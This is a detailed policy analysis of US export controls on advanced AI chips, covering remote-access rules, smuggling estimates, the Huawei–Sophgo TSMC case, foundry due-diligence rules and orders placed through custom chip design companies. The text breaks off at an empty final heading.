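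Data centres that were providing this much compute to covered companies before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. In practice, the rule threatens an operator's future chip purchases, so an operator that needs no more American chips has less reason to comply.

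Data centres in the United States are outside the rule, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company can therefore still rent chips in Virginia that it may not be able to rent in Osaka. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap. It would let BIS control remote access to an item when using it "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to the bill text quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

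### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

The October 2023 rule required a licence to ship controlled chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. In the explanation that accompanies the November 2026 rule, BIS maintains that these words always covered shipments to a foreign data centre if such an entity was the centre's exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of its total compute. BIS tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

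BIS's reading and the new threshold can give opposite results. If a data centre has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to one Chinese company, it provides 9.5 million TPP, which is below the new threshold, but the Chinese company uses 60 per cent of the compute. On BIS's reading, a supplier that shipped the chips for this purpose in 2024 needed a licence. A data centre that rents 1,000 of its 10,000 H100s to Chinese companies exceeds the new threshold, but those companies use only 10 per cent of its compute, far below the 50 per cent test.

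Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and there are good reasons to doubt them. The 2023 rule did not mention renting, BIS had twice advised that computing services were not exports, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. In BIS's favour, its old advice concerned the service of providing compute, whereas the 2023 rule concerned shipments of chips, so a company could be free to sell computing time and still need a licence to import hardware on a Chinese customer's behalf. The phrase "for an entity" can be read that way, but few companies would have guessed the 50 per cent figure. WilmerHale also doubts that existing law authorises every part of the new control.

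The uncertainty affects how well the control works, because an operator that admits to past rentals in a licence application may be giving BIS evidence against itself or its supplier. BIS would probably learn more about the rental market if it promised not to punish companies for rentals they disclosed by the deadline.

### Five countries where chips tend to disappear

The November 2026 rule also requires a licence for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS regards these countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with a prohibited one. It can add more countries, and has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing.

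Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report naming the parties, their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. An American cloud company can therefore import servers into Malaysia without this licence, but it needs a separate one under the data-centre control if it rents too much of their compute to covered companies. BIS learns from the reports where the chips first went, but it would need inspections or a location check built into the chips to find out whether they are still there a year later.

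Trade statistics give some idea of how much hardware has been diverted to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ, and not every server contains AI chips, so the $3.2 billion gap does not prove smuggling. But officials can calculate the gap every month without anyone's cooperation and see whether it shrinks after a new rule. Smugglers may respond by shipping through another country, so officials should look at China's combined imports from all its neighbours.

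### How much compute China smuggles and rents

In a 2025 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used public sources and a probabilistic model to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In one reported case, a smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s.

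Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts in H100-equivalents and covers a longer period. Indictments and investigative reports point to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Including undetected smuggling, Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's compute. Most of that median is smuggling that Epoch infers investigators missed, and they may be better at finding large shipments than small ones.

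Official purchase records give far smaller numbers. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. Suppliers had included the chips in much larger contracts. These records are strong evidence about individual buyers but cover only a small part of the market, and most companies do not publish what they buy.

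Estimates of rented compute depend even more on modelling. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, counting legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and compute rented abroad. It put the rented share at more than a third. That would leave about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, which roughly agrees with the 2 million implied by Epoch's figures if Epoch did not count rented chips.

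By November ChinaTalk had built a new model and put the rented share at about a fifth. Because the model changed, it is impossible to tell whether renting had become less important. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) adds that rented chips are in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. They make up about a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, another US think tank, expected renting to supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

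These figures are too uncertain to show whether a rule has cut China's compute by a tenth, but they suggest that renting and smuggling each supplied hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents while the main controls were in force. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs in recent models from four Chinese companies that they had been trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. Since those companies could not lawfully buy Blackwell chips, they must have rented them or obtained smuggled ones. If similar signs appear in models that Chinese companies begin training well after February 2027, the companies are probably getting around the November 2026 rule, unless BIS has licensed the rentals or the companies rented the chips in the United States.

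### How far a small number of sellers helps

Concentration makes the first sale easy to control. BIS can explain a new threshold to a handful of designers and expect them to apply it to nearly every order. But concentration does not show BIS where the chips go after that sale. A chip may pass from the designer to a server maker, a distributor, a reseller and then a data centre, which may sell its computing time to any number of customers. In the cases that CNAS (2025) collected, most of the Chinese chip sellers interviewed said they worked with several distributors, so closing one route may not stop them.

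Before November 2026, there was also no general duty to report rentals. According to CNAS (2026), cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share what they knew with the government. This weakens the suggestion in Carnegie Endowment (2026) that unregulated cloud access helps Washington see what Chinese technology companies are working on, because the government can learn little if providers need not tell it who their customers are. Carnegie also suggests that such access preserves American market share and leverage for later, and the commercial argument may be sound. A rule that allowed most rentals but required operators to report them would give the government more information than either unregulated access or a ban.

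The November 2026 rule relies on the sellers' market position to get some of this information. An operator that will not identify its customers risks losing access to every major supplier at once, and it cannot easily buy comparable chips elsewhere. Nvidia used its market position earlier that month, when it told data-centre operators that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That condition fits BIS's reading of the 2023 rule but would not satisfy the new one, because a data centre with 1,600 H100s could rent 49 per cent of them to Chinese companies and exceed 12,000,000 TPP.

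Most operators currently have to keep buying chips, because the supply of compute is growing so fast that an operator with only old chips soon falls behind. If that growth slowed, more of the world's compute would be run by operators who aren't buying new chips and so can't be threatened with losing an order. BIS would then have to find and penalise them individually, and ChinaTalk already doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for it.

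## Checking customers at the foundry: the Huawei–Sophgo case

Export limits on AI chips work only if someone recognises the chips they cover. Nvidia's GPUs are easy to recognise because Nvidia publishes their specifications, but a foundry making a bare die for a lesser-known designer may have only the customer's word for how fast the finished chip will be and who will use it. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, that turned up in Huawei's AI chips. BIS responded with a rule that makes foundries presume certain chips are controlled unless a trusted party shows otherwise.

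### From Sophgo's orders to the Entity List

TSMC used to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. In 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September.

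Sophgo had links to Bitmain, a large maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines, and sold processors under its own name. According to the US House Select Committee on China (2026), TSMC produced roughly $500 million of wafers for Sophgo, which ordered them as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. The committee calls Sophgo a front company, but Sophgo had real products and a plausible reason to order AI dies, so it would probably have passed a check that looked only for shell companies.

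In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. It told TSMC before publishing the finding. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department and stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose order matched the die. In November, Reuters reported that the department had ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with AI chips of the 7-nanometre generation or better. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry rule, reports 16 additions in that action, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

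Sophgo denied ever having a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove this. Huawei said it had produced no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule took effect. The teardown is strong evidence that TSMC made the die, and TSMC can tell from its own records whose masks it used. There is much less public evidence about how the dies got from Sophgo to Huawei. Huawei's statement could be literally true if it bought the dies from someone other than TSMC.

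The chip's expected speed was enough reason for TSMC to refuse Sophgo's order, even if it did not know Huawei was behind it. On the usual published figures, the Ascend 910B performs about 320 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 5,120. Supplying a chip that fast to any company in China, including Sophgo, requires a licence.

The US government can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules, which comes to $1 billion for $500 million of wafers. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of that size. In August 2026, twenty-two months after the teardown, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, still described the penalty as "potential".

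### How many dies reached Huawei

Estimates of how many dies TSMC made range from about 2 million to 3 million. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and Huawei had all of them. A month later Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made almost 3 million dies matching the design Sophgo ordered, and that they had probably gone to Huawei. SemiAnalysis, which the committee cites for the $500 million figure, estimated about 2.9 million.

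A rough calculation shows that these figures are compatible. $500 million buys 50,000 7-nanometre wafers if each costs about $10,000. The die measures about 665 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer, and TSMC would have printed about 4 million. Huawei would have received 2 million working dies at a yield of 50 per cent, and 2.9 million at 72 per cent. Either yield is plausible for such a large die, and CSIS gave its figure as a minimum.

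Outsiders can check an estimate based on wafer purchases but not the CSIS figure, which may come from official records. The wafer estimate, however, depends on a price that TSMC does not publish and on the assumption that every matching die went to Huawei. The difference between the two figures hardly matters for judging the control, because Huawei puts two of these dies in each Ascend 910C and even the low estimate is enough for a million of those chips before packaging losses.

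### What a foundry can verify

A foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using and the area of the die, and from these it can estimate the number of transistors. It cannot easily tell how fast the finished chip will be. BIS found that contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file even when analysis is allowed. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may not see how many dies go into one chip or whether the chip includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The foundry can ask who owns the customer, but it does not see where the customer sends the chips.

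In October 2023 BIS had tried to help foundries with a "red flag", a warning sign that a seller must investigate before it ships. The flag applied to any product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors, which the flag did not cover, could also exceed the performance limits.

The Ascend die was probably one of them. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made with the same generation of technology, has 54 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres. At that density, the 665-square-millimetre Ascend die would have about 44 billion. The flag also depended on what was in the finished package. A foundry that shipped bare dies to an outside packaging company would see no HBM, and a customer could have two dies, each below the level, joined in one package. BIS described the second possibility when it explained why it was replacing the flag as the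 main test.

### The January 2025 rule, step by step

BIS published the new rule on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It starts from facts that a foundry can establish itself or with a packaging company's help:

1. The foundry checks the process. If it is making a logic die (one that computes rather than stores data) at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below, or with transistors that stand up from the silicon surface, it must presume that the die is a controlled data-centre chip. The die then falls into category 3A090.a, the stricter of the two in the export rules.
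2. The foundry checks who designed the die. If the designer is approved or authorized, the presumption is overcome and the foundry may accept the designer's statement about the chip's performance.
3. If the designer has neither status, the foundry can overcome the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attesting that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
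4. Alternatively, an approved packaging company can package the chip and give the same attestation.
5. If none of these routes is open, the foundry must treat the die as controlled and obtain a licence wherever the export rules require one for such chips.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no figure for 2028. Under a literal reading, the limit would drop back to 30 billion that year, which BIS almost certainly did not intend, so a foundry planning 2028 orders should ask BIS for clarification.

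BIS also prescribes how to count transistors. The foundry multiplies the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit in a square millimetre, whether or not the designer used all that space. The attesting company then adds up the counts for all the dies in the package. The foundry therefore does not need to open the customer's design file.

Suppose that in early 2026 a designer with neither status ordered a 7-nanometre die of 220 square millimetres. TSMC's process can fit about 91 million transistors in a square millimetre, so the die would count as having 20 billion. If ASE, an approved packaging company, put one die in each package, it could attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the presumption would no longer apply. If ASE put two of these dies in one package, the chip would count as having 40 billion, and the presumption would still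 apply to both dies. The higher limits that later apply to chips without HBM would not help either, because the two-die chip would exceed the 35 billion allowed in 2027 and would not be below 40 billion, as required from 2029.

Sophgo's order would have failed this test. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have been approved or authorized, and its die has about 60 billion transistors by BIS's counting method, twice the limit. TSMC would have had to apply for a licence even if it knew nothing about Huawei.

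But the number of transistors is only a rough guide to performance. If computing power is proportional to area, a die slightly less than half the size of the Ascend 910B's would count as having just under 30 billion transistors and still have a TPP of about 2,500. Its performance density would be about 7.7, above the limit of 5.92, so it would need a licence for China. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip, but this calculation suggests that BIS was too confident. With the attestation, the foundry no longer has to presume that a chip exceeds the performance limits, but a chip that does exceed them remains controlled.

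### Approved and authorized designers

BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025. They include Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, as well as less obvious chip designers such as Boeing and the payments company Block. A committee of several US agencies decides who joins the list. It considers a company's export-control record, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. A company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country is ineligible, because BIS thinks it could come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information.

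The same rule lists 24 approved packaging companies, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. Six are South Korean. An approved company may attest to the number of transistors in a package, but does not have to find out who will use the chip.

Authorized status is for designers that BIS has not vetted individually. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which cover most US allies and several other countries, and must have no base or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. They must also agree to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry fills in a vetting form and sends BIS a quarterly report listing the designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. The form includes questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. An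 unresolved "yes" is a red flag that the foundry must investigate before proceeding.

BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make these chips, while many more companies design or package them. It also expected the arrangement to leave most trade unaffected, since designers in the eligible places account for the vast majority of the foundries' revenue.

A designer's approved or authorized status can also affect whether its controlled chips can be exported without a licence. Nvidia's dies are in fact controlled, so overcoming the presumption would not by itself let TSMC send them abroad for packaging. A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing permits shipments to private companies outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries for development, production or storage. Since January 2025, it has covered the most powerful chips only if an approved or authorized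 company designed them.

The original rule made authorized status temporary. Designers had to apply for approval to keep it after 13 April 2026, and it would expire 180 days after they applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to result in about 20 more approved designers.

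A company that applies on the last day of 2026 will remain authorized until 29 June 2027. If BIS has not decided by then, the company loses that status through no fault of its own. Because delays can cut off honest customers in this way, anyone running such a list should publish how long decisions take.

Authorized status is also the easiest part of the rule for a dishonest customer to exploit. A company in an eligible country with a hidden Chinese owner could give false information and look like hundreds of ordinary designers. The foundry's questions and the quarterly reports may expose it, but the first report can reach BIS up to four months after a shipment. Approved status is harder to obtain, but even an approved company may be ordering for a customer the foundry never meets.

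### Was the rule in force?

Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that a die is controlled, but another part of the regulations determines which destinations it needs a licence to export to. The worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, so its status became unclear in May 2025, when the administration decided not to enforce that rule.

A foundry could have reasoned that it needed no licence to ship a die to a country outside the older restrictions, even if it had to presume the die was controlled. The headquarters test would still have stopped a customer known to have a Chinese parent, but it was little help against customers that hid their owners, which were the ones BIS had written the foundry rule to address.

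BIS extended deadlines in the rule in April 2026, which suggests it considered the rule still in force. But neither the extension nor the guidance of 31 May 2026 settled where a licence was needed. Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* explains that the guidance concerned Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad.

On 6 August 2026 Moolenaar sent BIS a letter asking it to remove the doubt. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) announced the letter four days later. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule, but he worried that one of them might adopt the other reading or use it as a defence if BIS later took action. He suggested that BIS issue guidance, or formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and put a separate worldwide requirement for foundries into section 744.23 of the export regulations. He also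 asked for a briefing by the end of August on whether BIS had found any diversion caused by companies ignoring the rule.

BIS chose the second option in November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that a new provision in section 744.23 requires a licence for any category 3A090.a chip from the advanced generations, regardless of destination, if its designer is neither approved nor authorized. The foundry rule no longer depends on a regulation that BIS had promised not to enforce.

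### What changed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule also closed both attestation routes to designers from certain places. A designer can no longer use them if it, or the headquarters of its ultimate parent, is in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or any country in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The country groups include China and the other countries to which BIS extended its chip controls in 2023. BIS says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that want to use advanced factories elsewhere.

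| Designer | How a foundry could overcome the presumption before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Designer's status | The same |
| Authorized | Designer's status, with quarterly reports to BIS | The same, but from 2027 only for up to 180 days after applying for approval |
| Neither, with a location or parent in the listed countries | Attestation by the foundry or an approved packaging company | No route: needs a licence |
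| Neither, with no such link | Attestation by the foundry or an approved packaging company | The same |

The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of the two attestation routes. He says the change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and ordering chips that stay under the transistor limit. The change also affects designers with no Chinese connection. A start-up headquartered in Singapore cannot become authorized, so it needs approval or a licence. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli companies cannot become authorized either, and expects the change to immediately disrupt advanced-chip designers there that BIS has not already approved.

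### The shipments on hold

Within days, TSMC began halting affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, which carries a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Chinese designers would generally have to use the 28- and 40-nanometre generations, without HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption does not cover ordinary 28-nanometre chips, so TSMC seems to be going further than this part of the rule requires. It is also checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes more closely, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States and Europe. On 20 November TSMC told Reuters that it would comply with the new regulations but would not comment on market rumours.

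The holds also affect phone chips. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung told Chinese consumer-electronics customers of suspensions while they applied for licences. TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Samsung's customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit Kunlun, but the Financial Times did not establish that Samsung had suspended shipments to either. An industry insider expected the United States to grant licences for phone chips, perhaps after long delays.

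Accounts differ on how far the rule extends. BIS introduced the presumption about 16- and 14-nanometre chips in January 2025, and a foundry can overcome it for any approved or authorized designer. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek are all approved, so the rule should not hold up their phone processors. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, however, describes the presumption as new and as covering all chips of those generations. Citing Nikkei Asia, it also reports holds on orders from Chinese and non-Chinese designers. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed the pause and that Tom's Hardware gave neither the number of shipments nor the length of the delays.

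The January 2025 rule's presumption can cover even a simple television chip with far fewer than 30 billion transistors. It applies both to chips above that limit and to chips whose transistor count no trusted party can confirm. Neither TSMC nor an approved packaging company may now confirm the count for a Chinese designer, so the actual count no longer matters. A single die at the 16-nanometre generation could not reach the limit. The largest die a scanner can print in one exposure is about 858 square millimetres, which would hold about 25 billion transistors at roughly 29 million per square millimetre.

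### What industry objects to, and how BIS answers

Companies' main complaint is that a rule about AI chips delays many other products. Nikkei's unnamed source called it "very strict" and said it would hit phone processors, self-driving systems and start-ups in several Asian countries. Chipmaking schedules are tight, so a designer can miss a whole product season if BIS approves a licence months late. Morrison Foerster says parts of the November 2026 rule were not widely expected and will greatly affect a wide range of industries. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies.

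In BIS's defense, it wrote the January 2025 rule partly because foundries had asked for a clear, objective way to tell whether a chip exceeded the limits, and a presumption based on the manufacturing process is about as objective as such a test can be. BIS also had evidence that customers lied about performance and ordered through intermediaries and shell companies, so a rule that relied on customers' honesty would not have stopped them.

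These are good reasons for the January 2025 rule but weaker ones for ending the foundry's own attestation. When TSMC packages a chip itself, it knows how many dies are inside without relying on the customer. BIS had argued in 2025 that this made the foundry's assessment credible and reliable. The better argument for the change is that a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can still exceed the performance limits, but this does not apply to much smaller chips. BIS could let foundries attest for designers in the listed countries when a chip is below a lower limit, such as 10 billion transistors. Simple television and car chips would then no longer need a licence, though the largest phone processors still would.

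### How to tell whether the checks work

A private company exposed the Sophgo orders by buying a product and opening it, and that remains one of the best ways to test whether the checks work. But if TechInsights or a similar firm finds a TSMC die in a new Chinese AI chip, the die may come from the stock that Huawei built up before the rule. An investigator has to use markings, design changes or TSMC's records to establish when TSMC made it. A die that exceeds the performance limits and that TSMC made for an unlicensed Chinese customer after January 2025 would show that the checks had failed. Finding only older dies would be encouraging but would not rule out smaller leaks.

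BIS could also compare what designers order with what they sell. A company that buys 2 million large AI dies should be able to identify the customers, servers or data centres they went to. The quarterly reports give BIS the quantities for authorized designers, and it could ask packaging companies how many finished chips they delivered and where. A large unexplained difference would justify an inspection before the next order. The comparison would work less well for a designer that uses the chips in its own data centres, because it would have no sales to count.

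Licence statistics would help show whether the November 2026 changes are justified. If BIS approves nearly all the held orders because they are for phones and televisions, the rule is delaying a lot of harmless trade, though it may also deter other customers from applying. If many applicants withdraw when BIS asks who owns them or what the chip is for, the checks are probably finding problems. BIS could publish the number of applications, approvals, refusals and withdrawals, and how long each application took, without naming customers.

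It should also publish at least a summary of its answer to Moolenaar's question about diversion. A report of no cases would mean little unless BIS also disclosed how many customers it had investigated and how it had chosen them.

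## Orders placed through custom chip design companies

A foundry's checks begin with the company that places the order, but in a custom chip project that company is often working for someone else. A custom chip design company such as Broadcom or Alchip prepares the customer's chip for manufacture, and usually also orders the wafers, arranges the packaging and delivers the finished chips. A buyer that cannot get a finished AI chip, or cannot open an account at TSMC, can therefore commission a chip without dealing with the foundry. To stop such a buyer, checks have to cover the design company's customer.

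### What the design companies do

Broadcom and Marvell are the two large American companies in this business. Broadcom's best-known project is Google's TPU, and Marvell has worked on chips for Amazon. Besides engineers, the two companies supply circuit blocks that a customer might need years to develop, such as the links that carry data between chips. They also buy enough from TSMC to get capacity that a newcomer might not. MediaTek of Taiwan mainly sells phone processors but also takes custom projects. Alchip and Global Unichip, also Taiwanese, specialise in custom work, and TSMC is Global Unichip's largest shareholder. VeriSilicon of Shanghai designs chips for customers and licenses its own circuit blocks.

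Many smaller firms also design chips for clients. Semifive of South Korea won a $52 million contract for an AI accelerator from an American chip company, according to Design & Reuse's *SEMIFIVE Secures USD 52 Million AI Accelerator Contract with U.S. Fabless Company*. Even companies whose business is designing chips hire outside help, so a foundry cannot treat an order as suspicious just because it comes through a design company.

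Commissioning a chip usually takes two years or more from specification to volume deliveries, and the customer then needs software for a processor that nobody else uses. This route suits a large internet company with steady workloads much better than a buyer who wants a few thousand GPUs this year.

### What the foundry sees at each stage

The table assumes that the design company holds the foundry account.

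| Stage | What happens | Who knows the end customer | Whom the foundry sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The customer sets the speed, memory, power use and quantity | The design company | Usually nobody yet |
| Logic design | Engineers at one or both companies describe the circuits in code | The design company | The design company, if it asks for technical data about the manufacturing process |
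| Physical layout | The design company places the transistors and wiring and adds its own circuit blocks | The design company | The design company |
| Foundry order | The design company sends the layout file and pays for masks and wafers | The design company, and the foundry if it asks | The design company |
| Packaging | The foundry or a packaging company joins the dies and memory | The design company, and perhaps the packaging company from the delivery address | The design company |

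Customers vary in how much of the work they leave to the design company. Google's engineers do much of the TPU's logic design themselves, whereas a less experienced customer may provide little more than a specification. A customer with its own foundry account can buy only the layout work from the design company and order the wafers itself. The foundry then knows who the customer is but may not learn which design company helped.

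Even the design company knows only the customer that signed the contract. If that customer is a front for another company, the design company, like the foundry, may not know who the chips are for.

Knowledge of the chip's performance can also be split, because the customer knows how many computing units the design has, but the company that does the layout is better placed to say how fast they can run. Suppose a customer's logic design has 65,536 units, each of which performs one multiply-accumulate step on 16-bit numbers per clock tick. At 1 gigahertz, or a billion ticks a second, the chip performs 65.5 trillion steps a second, and its TPP is 2 × 65.5 × 16, or about 2,100. On a die of 700 square millimetres, its performance density is 3.0, and it needs no licence for China under the performance thresholds. If the finished layout can run at 1.5 gigahertz, the TPP rises to about 3,150 and the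 density to 4.5, and the same logic design needs a licence.

### Who counts as the designer

Under the January 2025 foundry rule, a foundry may accept a statement about a chip's performance if "the designer" is approved or authorized. The rule added five definitions to the regulations, including "front-end fabricator" and "OSAT", but none for "designer". BIS's explanation of the rule does not discuss chips that one company specifies and another lays out. The National Law Review's summary of the November 2026 changes does not mention a definition either, so it appears unclear which of the two companies counts as the designer.

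The answer can determine whether a foundry needs a licence. The table shows what each reading would mean for an AI chip with too many transistors for a foundry or packaging company to vouch for.

| Customer | Design company | If the design company is the designer | If the customer is the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Broadcom | Foundry may accept Broadcom's statement | Foundry may accept Google's statement |
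| A Chinese company | Broadcom | Foundry may accept Broadcom's statement | Foundry needs a licence |
| A Chinese company | Alchip or Global Unichip | Foundry may accept the statement if the design company is approved or authorized | Foundry needs a licence |
| A French start-up | VeriSilicon | Foundry needs a licence | Foundry may accept the start-up's statement if it is approved or authorized |

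BIS's wording gives some support to the first reading. BIS limits approved status to companies that have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so, because it thinks other companies cannot attest to a chip's performance. A customer that only lists its requirements has arguably designed nothing. The list of approved designers does not show which reading is right, because it includes Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, which also sell chips of their own, as well as several of their customers.

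The rule's purpose supports the second reading. BIS wanted to make it much harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips by ordering through entities that might misrepresent them. The rule would achieve little if a Chinese company could hire a Taiwanese company and have that company count as the designer.

This reading would also protect BIS's November 2026 ban on transistor-count attestations for Chinese designers. Foundries and packaging companies can still attest to transistor counts for a Taiwanese designer that is neither approved nor authorized. If a Taiwanese design company counts as the designer of a chip it makes for a Chinese customer, that customer can use these attestations to get around the ban.

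Ordering through Broadcom does not let a Chinese customer lawfully obtain a chip above the performance limits. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says the 2023 licence requirement for chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent applies when that company buys them "directly or indirectly". The definition of "designer" matters most when someone claims that a chip is below the limits, because it determines whose claim the foundry may rely on.

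Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious foundry would either require both companies to qualify or ask BIS for an advisory opinion. BIS could settle the question by treating every company that contributed the specification, logic or layout as a designer. That rule would be simple to state but would delay harmless projects whenever one small participant lacked the right status. A less disruptive rule would let an approved design company vouch for a chip's performance only if it also told the foundry and BIS who had commissioned the chip.

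### What is known about ByteDance and other Chinese customers

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the best-known possible example. *China's ByteDance collaborates with Broadcom to develop advanced AI chip* (Reuters, 24 June 2024) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the companies were developing a 5-nanometre AI processor. The chip would comply with US export limits, and TSMC would make it. A more cautious Bloomberg report, carried by Fortune (2024), cited one unnamed person who said the companies had discussed such a chip but had not reached a deal. The same person said Broadcom already supplied an older 7-nanometre AI processor for ByteDance's data centres.

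ByteDance called the Reuters report false the next day (Lv, 2024, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Denies Reported Tie-Up With Broadcom on Advanced AI Chip*). There is no public confirmation that Broadcom completed the 5-nanometre chip or that TSMC made it. The claim about the 7-nanometre chip comes from one anonymous source but is arguably more important, because it describes an existing supply of custom chips rather than a plan.

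Nothing in these reports suggests that either company broke the law. But custom chips that comply with the limits can still add a lot of compute. An order for 700,000 chips with a TPP of 2,300 each would be equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. A company the size of ByteDance could afford such an order, although the chips would need far more electricity and networking than the equivalent H100s.

The evidence about smaller Chinese customers is less specific. In October 2024, as the Sophgo affair was becoming public, Li reported in *Unveiling Sophgo* that TSMC was demanding detailed product and supply chain documents from new Chinese customers and rejecting many of them. Companies without a TSMC account were increasingly turning to Alchip and Global Unichip, while the Chinese companies VeriSilicon and Brite Semiconductor offered similar services to niche customers. Li names no projects or customers,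 so the article is evidence of an industry trend but not that any particular buyer evaded controls. Alchip denied any involvement with Huawei.

Li also describes Sophgo as guiding its own customers from design to manufacturing. Sophgo could therefore have given an innocent explanation for ordering a die that did not match its own products by saying that the die was for a client. There is no public evidence that it told TSMC this, but a foundry that accepts such an explanation without asking for the client's name learns little about who the die is for.

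In April 2021, BIS put Phytium, a Chinese processor designer, on the Entity List for helping build supercomputers for China's military. Phytium was a major customer of Alchip, which had Phytium's chips made at TSMC. Alchip stopped production for Phytium after the listing, and could act quickly because it knew which orders were Phytium's. The listing would have been harder to apply if Phytium had ordered through a company unknown to BIS.

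### Can BIS make the design companies responsible?

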